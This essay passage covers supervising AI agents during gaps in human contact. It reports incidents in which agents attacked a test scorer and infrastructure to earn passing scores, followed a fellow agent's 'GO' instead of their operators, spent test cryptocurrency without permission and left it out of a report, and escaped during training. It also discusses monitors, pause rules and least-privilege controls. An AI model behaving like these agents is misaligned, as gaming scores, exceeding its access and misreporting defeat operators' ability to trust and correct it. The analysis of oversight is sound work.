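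The agents had no safe way to abandon an impossible task. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched used the board. Many of the agents that joined the attack recognised that it was outside their assigned task.

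Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. The agents took extreme steps to reduce their uncertainty, but they were trying to learn what would earn a passing score rather than what their operators wanted, and they did not ask the operators. According to Platformer, the investigators found only three to six cases of an agent even briefly considering alerting a human. That count is approximate because Wijk and colleagues had to rely heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts.

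Some agents refused to take part. Another recognised that the attack went beyond its task and paused, but when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated the message as authorisation and continued. That fellow agent would probably have written "GO" whatever the operators wanted, so its message was no better evidence of what they wanted than the random lightning bolt in the off-switch game.

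No investigator reported evidence that the agents in these incidents were uncertain about what people wanted. Agents that pursue a passing score are much closer to Russell's standard model. The attack is strong evidence that agents need controls that work while nobody is watching, but it does not refute Russell's proposal, because nobody had tried it.

### Disclosures since October

At the start of October, OpenAI said it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Two weeks later it disclosed four more incidents. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months afterwards. Because of such delays, any count of these incidents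 is a minimum.

*OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a research agent that spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report. An operator who relied on that report after a gap in contact would not have known there was anything to correct. Operators therefore need records that the agent does not write itself.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. The suit alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times during tests and had made only 27 of the cases public, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), whose headline presents the allegation as an admission. The suit also alleges that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June and that OpenAI took the activity for part of the test. After another agent escaped during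 training on 20 September, OpenAI announced a pause, which the suit says lasted only five days. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI denies that it systematically neglects safety and argues that every major developer faces such risks. The Decoder gives some support to the second point, reporting that METR, which evaluates AI systems, has documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies.

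### Oversight before the agent acts

People who cannot watch an agent's every action can still decide beforehand what it may do. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea with the example of an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence, handling dozens of messages an hour. If she approves each reply, she loses the benefit of having the agent, but if she reviews only general patterns, she will miss a single reply that reveals a colleague's confidential work.

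Baum and colleagues propose anticipatory oversight, in which the operator writes a normative agenda that sets out rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must call on her. The agent plans and acts within that agenda. Afterwards she inspects its logs and reasons, and revises the agenda for the next run. Baum and colleagues intend this to supplement live intervention, not replace it.

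The engineer Thomas Sheridan described the supervisor of an automated system as planning the task, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. When operators lose contact with an agent, they can't monitor it or intervene. The quality of supervision during that gap therefore depends on the planning and teaching they do beforehand and what they learn from the result afterward.

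Baum and colleagues also borrow a test of control from philosophy. A system tracks a reason if it would behave differently if the reason were different. Some reasons are immediate, such as the intention to brake now, while others are more distant from the action, such as a plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A self-driving car can respond perfectly to every pedestrian and junction and still drive in a way that defeats the passenger's plan. An absent operator cannot supply new immediate reasons, so the agent has to work from her plans and values.

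A human assistant would often know an operator's reasons without being told. Baum and colleagues argue that people acquire such knowledge through training and shared experience, and that a manager can check it by asking whether they see why something matters. An operator can't rely on any of this with an AI agent, so she has to write her reasons down.

There is some evidence that conditions set in advance affect behaviour. After the July attack, OpenAI measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during the same test. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. This is the developer's own measurement, and it does not separate the effect of the system prompt from that of the software.

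Written conditions can still fail, and Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. The July attack appears to include at least three of these. Nobody had specified how an agent could safely abandon an impossible task (specification), agents joined the attack even though they had identified it as out of scope (compliance), and staff saw early signs without understanding them (inspection). A better agenda would have fixed only the specification failure. Ensuring compliance requires limits that the agent cannot remove, such as restricted access.

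Baum and colleagues hold that the operator must answer for what the agent does, even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. On this view, she is still answerable when she is out of contact with the agent.

### Rules that assume someone can step in

Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes human oversight a central safeguard for high-risk AI systems. Baum and colleagues observe that such laws usually rely on a person who either approves decisions or watches and can step in. Both arrangements suit systems with identifiable moments for intervention, which an agent taking a long stream of small actions may lack. Baum and colleagues consider anticipatory oversight, in which operators set conditions in advance, arguably compatible with Article 14. If so, operators could count those conditions as part of the oversight it requires.

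A stop button is of limited use if nobody knows when to press it, as OpenAI's staff found in July. The Act's requirement that the halt be *safe* is more useful during a gap in supervision, because designers have to work out in advance what a safe halt is. The agent could then also halt that way when it loses contact with its operators.

The international consensus on AI safety research that followed a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, and whose steering committee included Russell, takes a broader approach to agents. It lists ten principles for managing their risks. One is interruptibility, the ability of people to stop a running agent. This makes correction possible once somebody is paying attention, but it does not govern the agent's conduct until then. Two other principles are more useful when an agent is unattended. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access it needs, which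 limits the harm it can do while nobody is supervising it. Auditability helps the returning operator find out what happened.

Anthropic argues against laws that would require people to approve every action, saying this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though its data on experienced users give the conclusion some support. It would instead ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene, which again assumes that they are present.

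OpenAI has adopted a rule that comes closer to covering an absent supervisor. When a monitor raises one of its most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so they should also pause it if they remain unsure. The rule still needs someone to respond to the alert, and an agent can take many actions in 30 minutes. California's suit cites 17,600 actions against Hugging Face between 9 and 16 July, an average of roughly 50 every half hour. OpenAI says it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

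### Where the instructions are silent

No agenda can cover everything. Suppose the research leader is on a 12-hour flight. She has told her agent to keep unpublished work confidential and to answer journalists promptly. A journalist asks it to confirm a result before the evening, and the agent finds that she mentioned the result in a talk last week. Her instructions do not settle whether that made it public. In this invented example, the agent's options have the following values:

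| Reply | If she considers the result public | If she considers it confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the result | +10 | −50 |
| Say that she will answer after landing | +2 | 0 |

An agent that acts on the most likely reading of its instructions will confirm whenever "public" is more than 50 per cent likely, while one that averages the payoffs over both readings, weighted by their probability, will confirm only above about 86 per cent. At 80 per cent, confirming is worth −2 on average and the holding reply is worth 1.6, so the second agent sends the holding reply.

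Uncertainty helps here even if the agent never gets an answer. As shown earlier, an uncertain agent cut off from evidence acts like one certain of the average objective. But that average includes the severe loss from a breach of confidence, which the most likely reading leaves out. Above 86 per cent, the benefit ends, and the agent would hold back only under a more cautious rule, such as planning for the worst case.

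Uncertainty can also help the agent decide what to ask when she lands. Baum and colleagues mention uncertainty thresholds as one way to trigger a call to the operator. A threshold based only on probability would work poorly, because the agent might see a 50 per cent chance that she prefers "Kind regards" to "Best wishes" when the choice hardly matters. The agent should estimate what her answer would be worth. In the journalist's case, at 80 per cent, knowing her view of the result before replying would raise the expected value from 1.6 to 8, a gain of 6.4. If the wrong sign-off loses 0.1, knowing which one she prefers is worth 0.05. The agent should choose a sign-off itself and put questions like the journalist's at the top of its list.

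The agent can also treat the agenda as evidence of what she wants, much as inverse reward design treats a reward function. If every example in her confidentiality rule concerns draft papers, she probably wasn't thinking of talks, so the rule is weak evidence of what she wants in this case.

This assumes that the agent considers the right interpretation. If the message comes from a competitor posing as a journalist and the agent never thinks of that, confirming will look safer than it is. Researchers have also not established that language models' stated doubts match how often they misread people. The operator therefore has good reason to add a fixed rule, enforced by software outside the agent, that irreversible actions wait for her return unless she has expressly allowed them. In Anthropic's sample, such a rule would affect at most about one action in 125. It would restrict an agent that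 manages correspondence far more, because Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible. The operator would then have to decide before the flight which kinds of reply the agent may send without her.
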